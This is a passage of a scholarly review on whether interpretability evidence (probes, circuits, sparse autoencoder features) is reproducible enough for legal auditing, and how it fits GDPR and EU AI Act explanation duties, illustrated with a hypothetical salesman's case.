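The robbery case from the masking study, in which SaulLM changed its answer when the victim was a volunteer instead of a judge, suggests an experiment that would connect internal features to legal answers. A researcher would collect several hundred short cases in which the victim's occupation should not matter, and train a probe for occupation on other texts. The researcher would then measure the model's preference for "robbery" over "no robbery" in four versions of each case. Here are invented numbers for one case:

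| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| "Andy, a judge" | 2.0 |
| Occupation deleted from the text | 0.8 |
| "Andy, a judge", with the occupation feature suppressed | 1.1 |
| "Andy, a judge", with an equally large change in a random direction | 1.9 |

Deleting the word lowers the score by 1.2. Suppressing the feature lowers it by 0.9, of which 0.1 could be due to the disturbance itself, so the feature carries about (0.9 − 0.1) / 1.2 = 67% of the word's effect. If the share were close to zero, the occupation would still have influenced the verdict, perhaps through a feature for wealth or respectability instead. If suppression had a much larger effect than deletion, it may have damaged the model, which the researcher can check by repeating the intervention on files that mention no occupation.

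Deleting a word is easier than suppressing a feature and shows the lawyer most of what matters, so the internal test is useful only if it shows something more. It could do so in cases that only imply Andy's occupation, for instance by mentioning that the robbers found a wig and gown in his bag. These cases don't contain the word "judge", and deleting the wig and gown would also change the list of stolen goods. If suppressing the feature changed the verdict in these cases too, that would be good evidence that the model had inferred Andy's occupation and used it.

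The researcher should also include cases in which occupation is legally relevant. In England, assaulting a police officer who is carrying out their duties is a separate offence. Suppressing the feature should make the model miss this offence. If it doesn't, the intervention has probably failed to remove the information about occupation. The researcher should use half of the cases to choose the layer, feature and strength, and the other half to produce the results.

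*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) provides the closest precedent. The researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a model's activations on their biographies, using training data in which profession and gender were correlated. With Gemma-2-9B, the classifier was right for 70.8% of people in a balanced test, but for only 23.4% of the group on which it did worst. When they zeroed the features they had identified as related to gender, these figures rose to 81.5% and 69.8%. Retraining the classifier on what remained raised them to 96.9% and 91.5%, though a simpler probing method did almost as well.

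That task was easier than the proposed one because the classifier saw only the edited features. A model that writes a verdict can recover a victim's occupation from other tokens or later layers, so the researcher would have to suppress it in several places. Yin and colleagues' method also selected 59 features for Gemma-2-9B, so a single "occupation feature" is probably a simplification. The experiment requires access to the weights, so SaulLM is an obvious place to start. However, a result for SaulLM would not show how the model behind a commercial legal product treats judges and volunteers.

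## Whether two auditors would reach the same finding

Two research groups studied how small neural networks learn a type of multiplication and published contradictory accounts of the mechanism. Both papers passed peer review. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this episode to argue that the field needs auditing standards.

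Researchers can tolerate such a contradiction because later papers can resolve it, but a trial usually ends before anyone writes those papers. In the salesman's case, each side could hire an expert, and each expert could try many settings and present only the most helpful result. If reasonable settings lead to opposite findings, the court will learn little from either one. A company that files a description of its model with a regulator can select results in the same way, and usually has no opponent to challenge it.

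### One model and 15,840 analyses

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a technical file that describes their general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts who examined the same model with the same tool would file compatible statements.

The model was GPT-2 small, which has 156 components and 32,491 connections between them. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. A circuit here is a subset of the connections. To find one, an analyst has to choose:

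- a formula for scoring how much each connection matters
- a way of disabling the other connections, such as setting their values to zero
- the altered sentences that supply replacement values
- a measure of how well the remaining circuit does the task
- how well it has to do
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Mahale took every option from published code. One of the seven scoring formulas crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of options. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement for the technical file. Each statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale did not use a language model for this step, because variation in its output would have been impossible to separate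 from variation in the circuits.

| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Late layers, distributed | 6.5% |
| Five other statements | 15.3% |

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the two most common statements contradict each other. The most influential choice was the measure of success, but even pairs that used the same measure gave different statements 59.4% of the time. When pairs shared any other single choice, the rate was at least 70%. Mahale also tried statements meant for a person affected by a decision, which focus on the part of the input that mattered. Even in the simplest version, with only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs differed.

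### The flip rate and the filing criterion

The *flip rate* is the probability that two different analyses, picked at random, give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses, n is the number that gave a particular statement, and the sum covers all statements. Suppose an auditor runs ten analyses of the salesman's file, and six locate the relevant circuit in early layers and four in late layers. The flip rate is

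1 − (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 1 − 42/90 ≈ 53%

The most common statement, "early layers", has a share of 60%. Under Mahale's criterion, a statement is fit to file only if its share is at least 1 minus a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, the threshold is 80%, so the 60% share is too low, as was the 41.1% share for GPT-2.

The criterion is more lenient than it sounds. If eight of the ten analyses gave "early layers" and two gave "late layers", the statement would pass at a tolerance of 20%. But two auditors who each ran a different one of these analyses would disagree 36% of the time (the flip rate). With many analyses, a tolerance of 5% keeps the flip rate just under 10%.

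### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The figure of 73.2% probably exaggerates how often careful auditors would disagree, because it mixes circuits of very different sizes. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections received the same statement, which, based on the counts, must have been "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the analyses that gave that statement. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains almost a third of the model, so it explains very little. A third of all the circuits had only ten connections and did the task with about 51% accuracy, hardly better than guessing between two names. An auditor could reasonably reject both the largest and the smallest circuits before filing a finding.

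Comparing only circuits of equal size lowers the flip rate to 27.5%. The largest circuits, which had a flip rate of zero, pull that average down. For sizes from 10 to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. Random circuits of equal size had an average flip rate of 42.3%, so the discovered circuits contain some information about the model.

The study covers one task and one model, which is tiny and old by current standards. Nobody knows whether larger models would give steadier results. The study also tested only circuits, not probes or sparse autoencoder features. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on a second small model but had not done so as of August 2026.

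### Different circuits, possibly the same computation

Two circuits can consist of different connections and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones. In four of the five models, the connections shared by most word groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

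Mahale tested this possibility by comparing which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences on average, but some agreement is inevitable. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of sentences even if their mistakes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

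A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Mahale got 0.015, and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

The circuits clearly differ, but the test is weaker evidence that they carry out different computations. The smallest circuits barely do the task, so their mistakes would look unrelated either way. The most accurate ones agree on about 92% of sentences, so kappa for them depends mostly on a few errors. Makou and colleagues kept one method and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. Both results could be right if one method tends to find different parts of the same mechanism, while different methods find different mechanisms.

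Makou and colleagues recommend repeating an extraction several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. When testing a finished circuit, some researchers keep every outgoing connection of its components, including those that the method did not select. Makou and colleagues found that this made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than keeping only the selected connections. Two experts who test the same circuit differently could therefore give a court opposite opinions on whether it works.

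### Several explanations that fit equally well

Two auditors can disagree without either being mistaken. Suppose a tiny network outputs "yes" if exactly one of two parties, a company and a salesman, has signed a contract. It could check that at least one party signed and that they did not both sign. Or it could check whether the company signed without the salesman, or the salesman without the company. Both methods give the same outputs in all four possible situations, but their intermediate steps differ.

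Examining a network's internals may not settle which method it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found that many reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, and that a single circuit had several consistent interpretations. They also tested two algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether the output changed as it would under each algorithm. Both algorithms scored perfectly at several places in the network.

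Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. One could instead require only that it predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it. That would be enough if the salesman's lawyer only wants to know whether removing the agreement would change the answer, since every good explanation should give the same prediction. But if the lawyer needs to know whether the model found a duty of secrecy in the contract or in a statute, and both accounts pass every test, the lawyer would need more than that.

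Full-size language models have the same problem to some extent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. This is unfortunate for courts, because confidence is presumably lowest in close cases, which are the ones people litigate. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' values with values from other inputs.

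A finding may also not hold for the next version of a product. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 small networks all learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A vendor that retrains its model would therefore need a new audit, even if the model's answers stay the same.

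### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

An auditor who relies on features also needs to know whether a second autoencoder trained on the same activations would contain the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, differing only in their random starting values, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly all the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in almost none. Much longer training lowered that 10% only to about 8%.

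On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. If an expert's finding rests on five randomly chosen features, the chance that the other side's autoencoder contains all five is about 24% (0.75⁵). The real chance is probably higher, because experts choose features with large effects, and the unstable features had much less effect on the model's predictions.

Taken together, the unstable features cover nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise. Different runs can describe that region with different features, just as one surveyor can locate every point in a field by distances north and east, and another by distances northeast and northwest. An intervention on the whole region might therefore be easier to repeat than one on a single feature.

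Recurrence across runs is also a better check than a convincing label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, some features still got high scores for interpretability, but few of those features were stable across runs.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely report how consistent features are between runs. Earlier work had found an overlap as low as 30%, but they reached an average similarity of 0.80 (where 1 means identical) on a model with 160 million parameters. The rarest features averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96, so a feature for an unusual legal concept would probably be among the less stable ones.

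The two studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most repeatable. Song and colleagues got better results by allowing a fixed number of active features than by penalizing the sum of feature strengths. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% to 0.6% of features were unstable in the version with the penalty, although it reproduced the activations less accurately. The studies used different models and measures, so an auditor can't simply adopt either recommendation.

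An auditor also can't assume that two autoencoders that perform equally well contain the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with others trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, one type of autoencoder reconstructed activations about as well as the full version, but only 29% of its features had a close match in the full version. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with medium similarity, the feature from the smaller training run responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while its supposed counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

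The two auditors could avoid these differences by using the same published autoencoder. They would then get the same features every time, but they would also share any errors in the autoencoder, so their agreement would not show that the finding is correct. The finding would be more convincing if it also held with an autoencoder that neither auditor had chosen.

Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, argue that the instability comes from the method itself, because an autoencoder learns to copy one layer's activations without regard to how the model transforms them. They propose measuring numbers that describe how activations change from layer to layer, and prove that an analyst with enough data will always recover the same numbers. However, people can't read these numbers as an account of the computation, so the salesman's lawyer could not learn from them whether the agreement mattered.

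### The check in the legal-factor study

Zhang and Ashley, who looked for the 26 trade-secret factors in three models, ran a small repeatability test on one of them, Qwen3-8B. They drew new random samples from their training passages three times and selected the best five features for each factor again. They scored the overlap between two selections by dividing the number of features they shared by the number that appeared in either. Two selections with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, and two with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, and 22 of the 26 factors met it.

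The four factors that did not are F2 (the defendant bribed an employee), F8 (the information saved the defendant time or expense), and the two that could help the salesman, F11 (customer information) and F24 (public availability). The failure is fairly mild because ten further samples drew on only eight or nine different features for each of these factors, and the resulting classifiers remained accurate. But an expert who reported that "feature 39452 detects public availability" might find that the other side's expert had picked a different feature.

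Zhang and Ashley also didn't test the largest source of variation, which is retraining the autoencoder. They changed the passages but used the same published autoencoder throughout, so their result doesn't show whether the features would reappear in a retrained one.

### What a shared protocol would have to fix

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers continuously review each other's experiments, including failed replications and small corrections that would never become papers. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines for professional auditors. They also want tools that trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and warn people who rely on the claim if any of these turns out to be false.

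Their worked example is an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors repeat the experiment successfully, and the data and controls are sound. But the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". If restoring one component raises this probability from 10% to 20% while the probability of "not urgent" rises from 20% to 40%, the component seems important, but the model is still twice as likely to answer "not urgent". The auditors therefore reject the study's conclusion until someone repeats the experiment with a measure that compares the two answers, since an exact repeat would not expose the problem.

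Most of the items below come from their guidelines, applied to a test of whether the answer about the salesman depended on the agreement:

| What to fix in advance | In the salesman's case |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model prefers "liable" to "not liable" on this file |
| Materials | The exact model version, code, prompts and random seeds |
| Measure | The difference between the scores of the two answers |
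| Intervention | Replacing the feature's strength with its average over a named set of files |
| Features | Only those that recur in several separately trained autoencoders |
| Comparisons | Random directions, unrelated features and a model with scrambled weights |
| Pass mark | How large the effect must be, and how many settings must agree |

One objection is that the field is too young for standards and early rules could discourage better methods. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as patching are likely to last. They also warn that a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

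A more serious difficulty is that a protocol can lead every auditor to the same wrong finding if it requires them all to use the same misleading measure. Mahale's procedure avoids this by requiring the auditor to list all the defensible settings, with a published source for each, and report how many of them support the statement. The regulator then does not have to decide which setting is correct.

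But the result depends on who writes the list. In the example with six analyses for "early layers" and four for "late layers", a vendor could add 20 minor variations of a setting that favours "early layers". The share for "early layers" would rise from 60% to 26 out of 30, or 87%, and the statement would pass at a tolerance of 20%. To prevent this, both sides' experts could agree on the list, and on how much each kind of setting counts, before either runs the model on the salesman's file.

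## Whether feature-level evidence satisfies data protection and AI law

A finding that every auditor can reproduce helps the salesman only if the law entitles him to it or requires someone to produce it. The two EU laws that come closest to doing so are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data about them, and the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their use.

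Suppose the salesman's case is in an EU country, and he has insurance that pays for a lawyer. The insurer gives the company's claim letter and his reply to a language model, which puts his chance of winning at 35%. Software that rejects any case below 50% then refuses to fund his, and no employee reviews the refusal. In court, the judge's clerk uses a different model and gets the answer "liable". The GDPR mainly helps the salesman against the insurer, while the AI Act mainly concerns the court.

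### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

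The insurer's refusal is fully automated, and losing the money for a lawyer is arguably a significant effect. The judge's decision falls outside Article 22 as long as the judge really makes it. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts how the EU's top court drew this line in the SCHUFA case (2023), where it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A judge who approved whatever the model answered might cross the same line. (Data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so the salesman would have to raise this within the court system.)

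The leading case on what a person must be told about an automated decision is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had judged her unable to afford it. When she asked how the firm had assessed her, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the actual assessment.

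A court in Vienna asked what the firm had to disclose. Its expert proposed the mathematical formula, the woman's value for every factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because they are not concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The firm also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had sent her.

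Suppose tests on the insurer's model show that the estimate would have been 40% without the salesman's confidentiality agreement and 60% without the company's accusation that he "stole" the list. The insurer could reply to him in several ways:

| Reply | Would it satisfy the judgment? |
|---|---|
| "Our system considers the facts and the law" | No, it doesn't tell him which of his data counted or how |
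| "You signed a confidentiality agreement" | No, the agreement did not decide the result |
| A list of 50 features with their strengths and effects | No, he could not understand it |
| "Without the accusation of theft, the estimate would have been 60% and we would have paid" | Probably |

The words "actually applied" favour faithful explanations over merely plausible ones, so an insurer that forwarded the model's written reasons without testing them would be taking a risk. However, the last reply doesn't need interpretability research. The Court of Justice suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, and the insurer can find that out by editing the letters and running the model again. Features and probes would be useful mainly for checking that the reply is true.

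### Trade secrets and the model's supplier

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country may not decide this conflict in advance. A firm that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when access would reveal data about other people.

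An insurer that rents a language model may not have its activations, but the duty to explain falls on the insurer and not on the supplier. It could meet that duty with tests on the model's inputs. If a dispute requires more, the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand all the information it needs from the insurer and from companies that process data on the insurer's behalf. Feature-level evidence could therefore reach an authority without ever reaching the salesman. (Obtaining it through a lawsuit is a separate matter.)

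### Which legal tools the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the Act's explanation duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

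The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret this list. The draft includes tools that write draft judgments, even in small claims, and tools that select precedents by analysing the facts of a case. It excludes ordinary search, transcription and the anonymisation of judgments.

Tools for the parties and their lawyers are outside point 8(a), because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. Two products built on the same model could therefore be subject to very different obligations. For example, a court's tool that answers "liable" is high-risk, but the tool the company's lawyers used to write their brief is not. A tool used by the salesman's insurer is not high-risk either, because Annex III is exhaustive and covers life and health insurance but not insurance for legal costs.

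In the Commission's view, the provider's intended purpose determines whether a use falls within Annex III, and human involvement has no effect. A clerk who pastes filings into a general chatbot is a harder case, because the chatbot's provider may never have intended it for courts. Under Article 25, a court that adopts such a chatbot for this purpose may take on the provider's duties.

A provider can also exempt an otherwise high-risk system if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The two other grounds for exemption are improving finished human work and detecting patterns in past decisions. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly. A tool that refers an official to the relevant legal provisions can be preparatory, but one that recommends a result or evaluates the individual case can't. A tool that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases would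 qualify, but not if it also recommended whether to admit them.

Providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless parts. If one component extracts the facts, another finds similar cases and a third suggests text for the judgment, the Commission considers them together. The exemption also doesn't cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. A tool that rated the salesman's reliability as a witness would presumably count as profiling.

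The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. But people affected by a court's tool may still have no right to an explanation under the Act because the company selling the tool considered it preparatory.

### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities.

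The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court presumably counts as a public authority, so it could install a drafting tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

The status of Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, is less clear. The postponement covers only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part. The concession for older systems also covers the whole Act, and every system now in use predates December 2027. Article 86 therefore appears to apply to no system at present, and the salesman would be unwise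 to rely on it before a court settles the question.

### What the AI Act requires people to explain

Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Articles 13 and 14 deal with the provider's duties to the deployer. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to come with instructions that explain its limits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly (taking account of the available interpretation tools), stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and disregard it when necessary.

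In the salesman's case, the overseer is the clerk or the judge. A screen full of feature numbers would not help either one interpret "liable", but a short warning that the answer changes when "took" replaces "stole" would. The provider could produce that warning by editing the text. An internal test could add a different warning, for example that the answer depended strongly on features associated with hidden instructions in the file. But the provider would have to show that clerks who see such warnings make better decisions, because they will soon ignore a warning that appears on every second case.

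The provider must also keep a technical file containing the information listed in Annex IV. Point 2(b) of the amended text, as Mahale quotes it, calls for "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider could describe this without feature-level evidence by explaining how the product searches for cases, how its developers trained the model, and how the product combines the search with the model. A claim about circuits would be more specific, but it would make the file less reliable if it changed with the analyst's settings, as Mahale's did.

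Point 2(e) is more favourable to interpretability because it calls for an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. A provider arguably has to consider whether internal tools would help, although it may conclude that citations and tested edits are enough. Either way, it must keep the assessment in the file, so an authority can ask why it rejected a tool that would have caught a known problem.

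The salesman has no right to see this file, but the amended Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request it through the market surveillance authority. If he suspects discrimination, a complaint to one of these bodies may be his best way to get someone to examine the provider's evidence.

Article 86 of the AI Act is the only one of these provisions that gives the affected person a right of their own. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where no other EU law already grants it.

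A court could probably comply without examining the model. The judgment gives the main elements of the decision, and a sentence such as "the clerk used a model to prepare a draft, which the judge then revised" describes the model's role. Disclosing even that would be a significant change for judges used to keeping their preparation private. The salesman could argue that "role" includes whatever inclined the model towards liability, since a biased draft plays a different role from a neutral one. The wording doesn't rule out this reading, but a court wouldn't have to accept it.

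### Comparable rights in the United States

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no general American right to an explanation. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 and 2023 the federal consumer finance regulator warned lenders that using a complicated model did not excuse them from this duty. It withdrew those warnings in May 2025, but the duty remains. New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. Colorado passed a law in May 2026 that will require explanations of important automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

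At least one state law gives a comparable right. Under the Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, a person affected by an important decision based on profiling can question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the business must also tell the person what they could have done, or could do in future, to get a different decision. The act covers many private businesses but not courts, so it would not help the salesman against the judge.

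A business can give a reason and suggest a different course of action without knowing anything about the model's features. Minnesota's law therefore creates more demand for reliable counterfactual statements than for mechanistic interpretability.

### Logs, counterfactual statements and readable models

Some ways of meeting these duties are simpler than producing feature-level evidence. A log of the prompt, the retrieved sources, the model version and the output is easy to keep, and it can prove that the product never retrieved the precedent that would have helped the salesman. But the log doesn't show what affected the model's answer.

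Counterfactual statements such as "had there been no accusation of theft, we would have paid" are closer to what the Court of Justice described, but they can be true and still mislead. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact makes it ineligible. A language model's explanation mentions only the assets. The family could reduce its assets, apply again and be refused because of the home.

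A refusal can have several independent reasons, each sufficient by itself. If an explanation is to help the person, it must mention at least one fact from *every* reason. Here are two examples:

| Reasons for the refusal | Explanation | Could changing the cited facts help? |
|---|---|---|
| {assets}, {home} | Assets | No, the home is still a reason |
| {assets, household size}, {income, household size} | Assets and household size | Yes, both reasons depend on household size |

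Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, including rules for food assistance, student aid and access to computer systems. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, citing just one correct reason almost never told the person enough to change the outcome. Of 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason for such a refusal, 37% would have left the person with another refusal. The strongest commercial models did much better, succeeding for 92% to 99% of such refusals. Asking the open models to list every rule that applied also helped those that had room to improve.

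The cases cover possible combinations of facts rather than a sample of real applicants, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. The rules were also explicit, so Arunkumar V could calculate the right answer. A language model estimating the salesman's chances has no such rules, so the insurer would have to search for independent reasons by removing several facts at once.

The problem also affects a person's ability to contest a decision. The salesman can't undo his signature, but he might prove that the agreement was invalid. If the insurer mentions only the agreement, and a second factor was also enough to produce the model's decision, he could win that argument and still get no money.

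A more radical alternative is to use a model simple enough to read as a whole. Cynthia Rudin argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasoned that any explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly accurate one would be the model itself. She also disputed that complicated models are always more accurate. Simple models often do about as well on tables of meaningful data, such as age and number of previous convictions.

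One of her example models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its accuracy was similar to that of COMPAS, the commercial program behind the risk score in *State v. Loomis*. A defendant can read the whole model and see that it treats young men differently from young women, but that doesn't make the rule lawful. As *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes, an explanation that correctly shows a model's bias is still faithful.

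Rudin's argument is strongest where people have already put the facts into a table, as with credit scores. Most legal work consists of documents, and a short list of rules cannot be applied directly to a brief. However, a court could divide the task. A language model would mark the legal factors in the file, the clerk would check each one, and a simple rule would combine them. Suppose the rule gives 2 points for a signed agreement and 1 for security measures, subtracts 4 if the customers are listed in a public directory, and suggests liability for any total above zero. The salesman would score 3, and would see that finding such a directory would lower his score to −1.

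The language model could still make mistakes in this design, but they would be easier to find. A clerk can check whether the file contains a signed agreement much more easily than whether the output "liable" depended on one. The drawback is that the rule can't account for an argument outside its catalogue, which may be the one a good lawyer would make.

The table shows roughly how each kind of evidence fits the duties:

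| Duty | Logs | Tested counterfactuals | Readable model | Feature-level evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): what was actually applied | Part of the answer | Often enough | Yes | As a check |
| AI Act Articles 13 and 14: interpretation and oversight | For checking sources | Yes | Yes | Only as a simple warning |
| AI Act Article 86: role and main elements | For the role | Helpful | Helpful | Probably not needed |
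| Annex IV, 2(b): general logic | No | In part | Yes | In part, if it is repeatable |
| Annex IV, 2(e): measures for interpretation | An option to assess | An option to assess | An option to assess | An option to assess |

None of these duties requires internal evidence. The strongest case for needing it comes from the prohibition in Article 22(4) of the GDPR, which bars automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin or health, except with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest recognised in law. Both exceptions also require suitable safeguards.

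Suppose the salesman's letter to the insurer contains small mistakes typical of a non-native speaker. The model could infer his ethnic origin from them and lower its estimate, even though the file never mentions his origin. The insurer could correct the mistakes and run the model again, but a higher estimate might mean only that the letter had become clearer. A probe could show whether the model had represented his origin, and suppressing the direction it identified could show whether that representation affected the estimate. Input tests might still be enough if many unrelated clues to his origin, such as a surname or a place of birth, all lowered the estimate.

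To train such a probe, the insurer would need texts labelled with people's ethnic origin, which is sensitive data. The Parliament and Council added Article 4a to the AI Act in the same 2026 regulation. It exceptionally allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require the insurer to do this research.

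### Explanations that comply without helping

Górski argues that technical explanations often produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally meets its duty but the customer learns nothing useful. In credit scoring, for example, a customer might be told that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account. He compares the difference between the two to the philosophical distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it.

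Other scholarship from 2026 supports the complaint. According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so. German researchers also showed that people can't use the most popular explanation methods to determine whether the decision was wrong. Even a perfect list of features would have this serious limitation, because the salesman could know that the model relied on the agreement without knowing whether the agreement was valid.

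Górski is right that the salesman needs a legal justification, but a justification can omit the real reasons for a decision. The two paragraphs about the agreement and the password give him a justification but conceal the influence of the word "stole". A technical finding that revealed this influence would be more useful than the justification. Górski lists contesting a decision among the uses of technical explanations, for instance when one shows that a model discriminates by age. The customer in his example can't change their age, but could take the figure to a lawyer to contest the decision.

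Explanations may also persuade people to accept decisions they ought to challenge. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. The researchers told some participants how the AI worked, told others how it had reached its recommendation, and gave the rest no explanation.

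On a seven-point scale, participants' confidence in the reliability of the process was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to participants feeling that the court respected them.

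The participants were imagining a ruling and could not check whether the AI had got it right, so their trust is not evidence that it was accurate. A false explanation might make people feel just as respected as a true one, and reduce appeals just as much. Real litigants may also react differently when they have money at stake and a lawyer to advise them.

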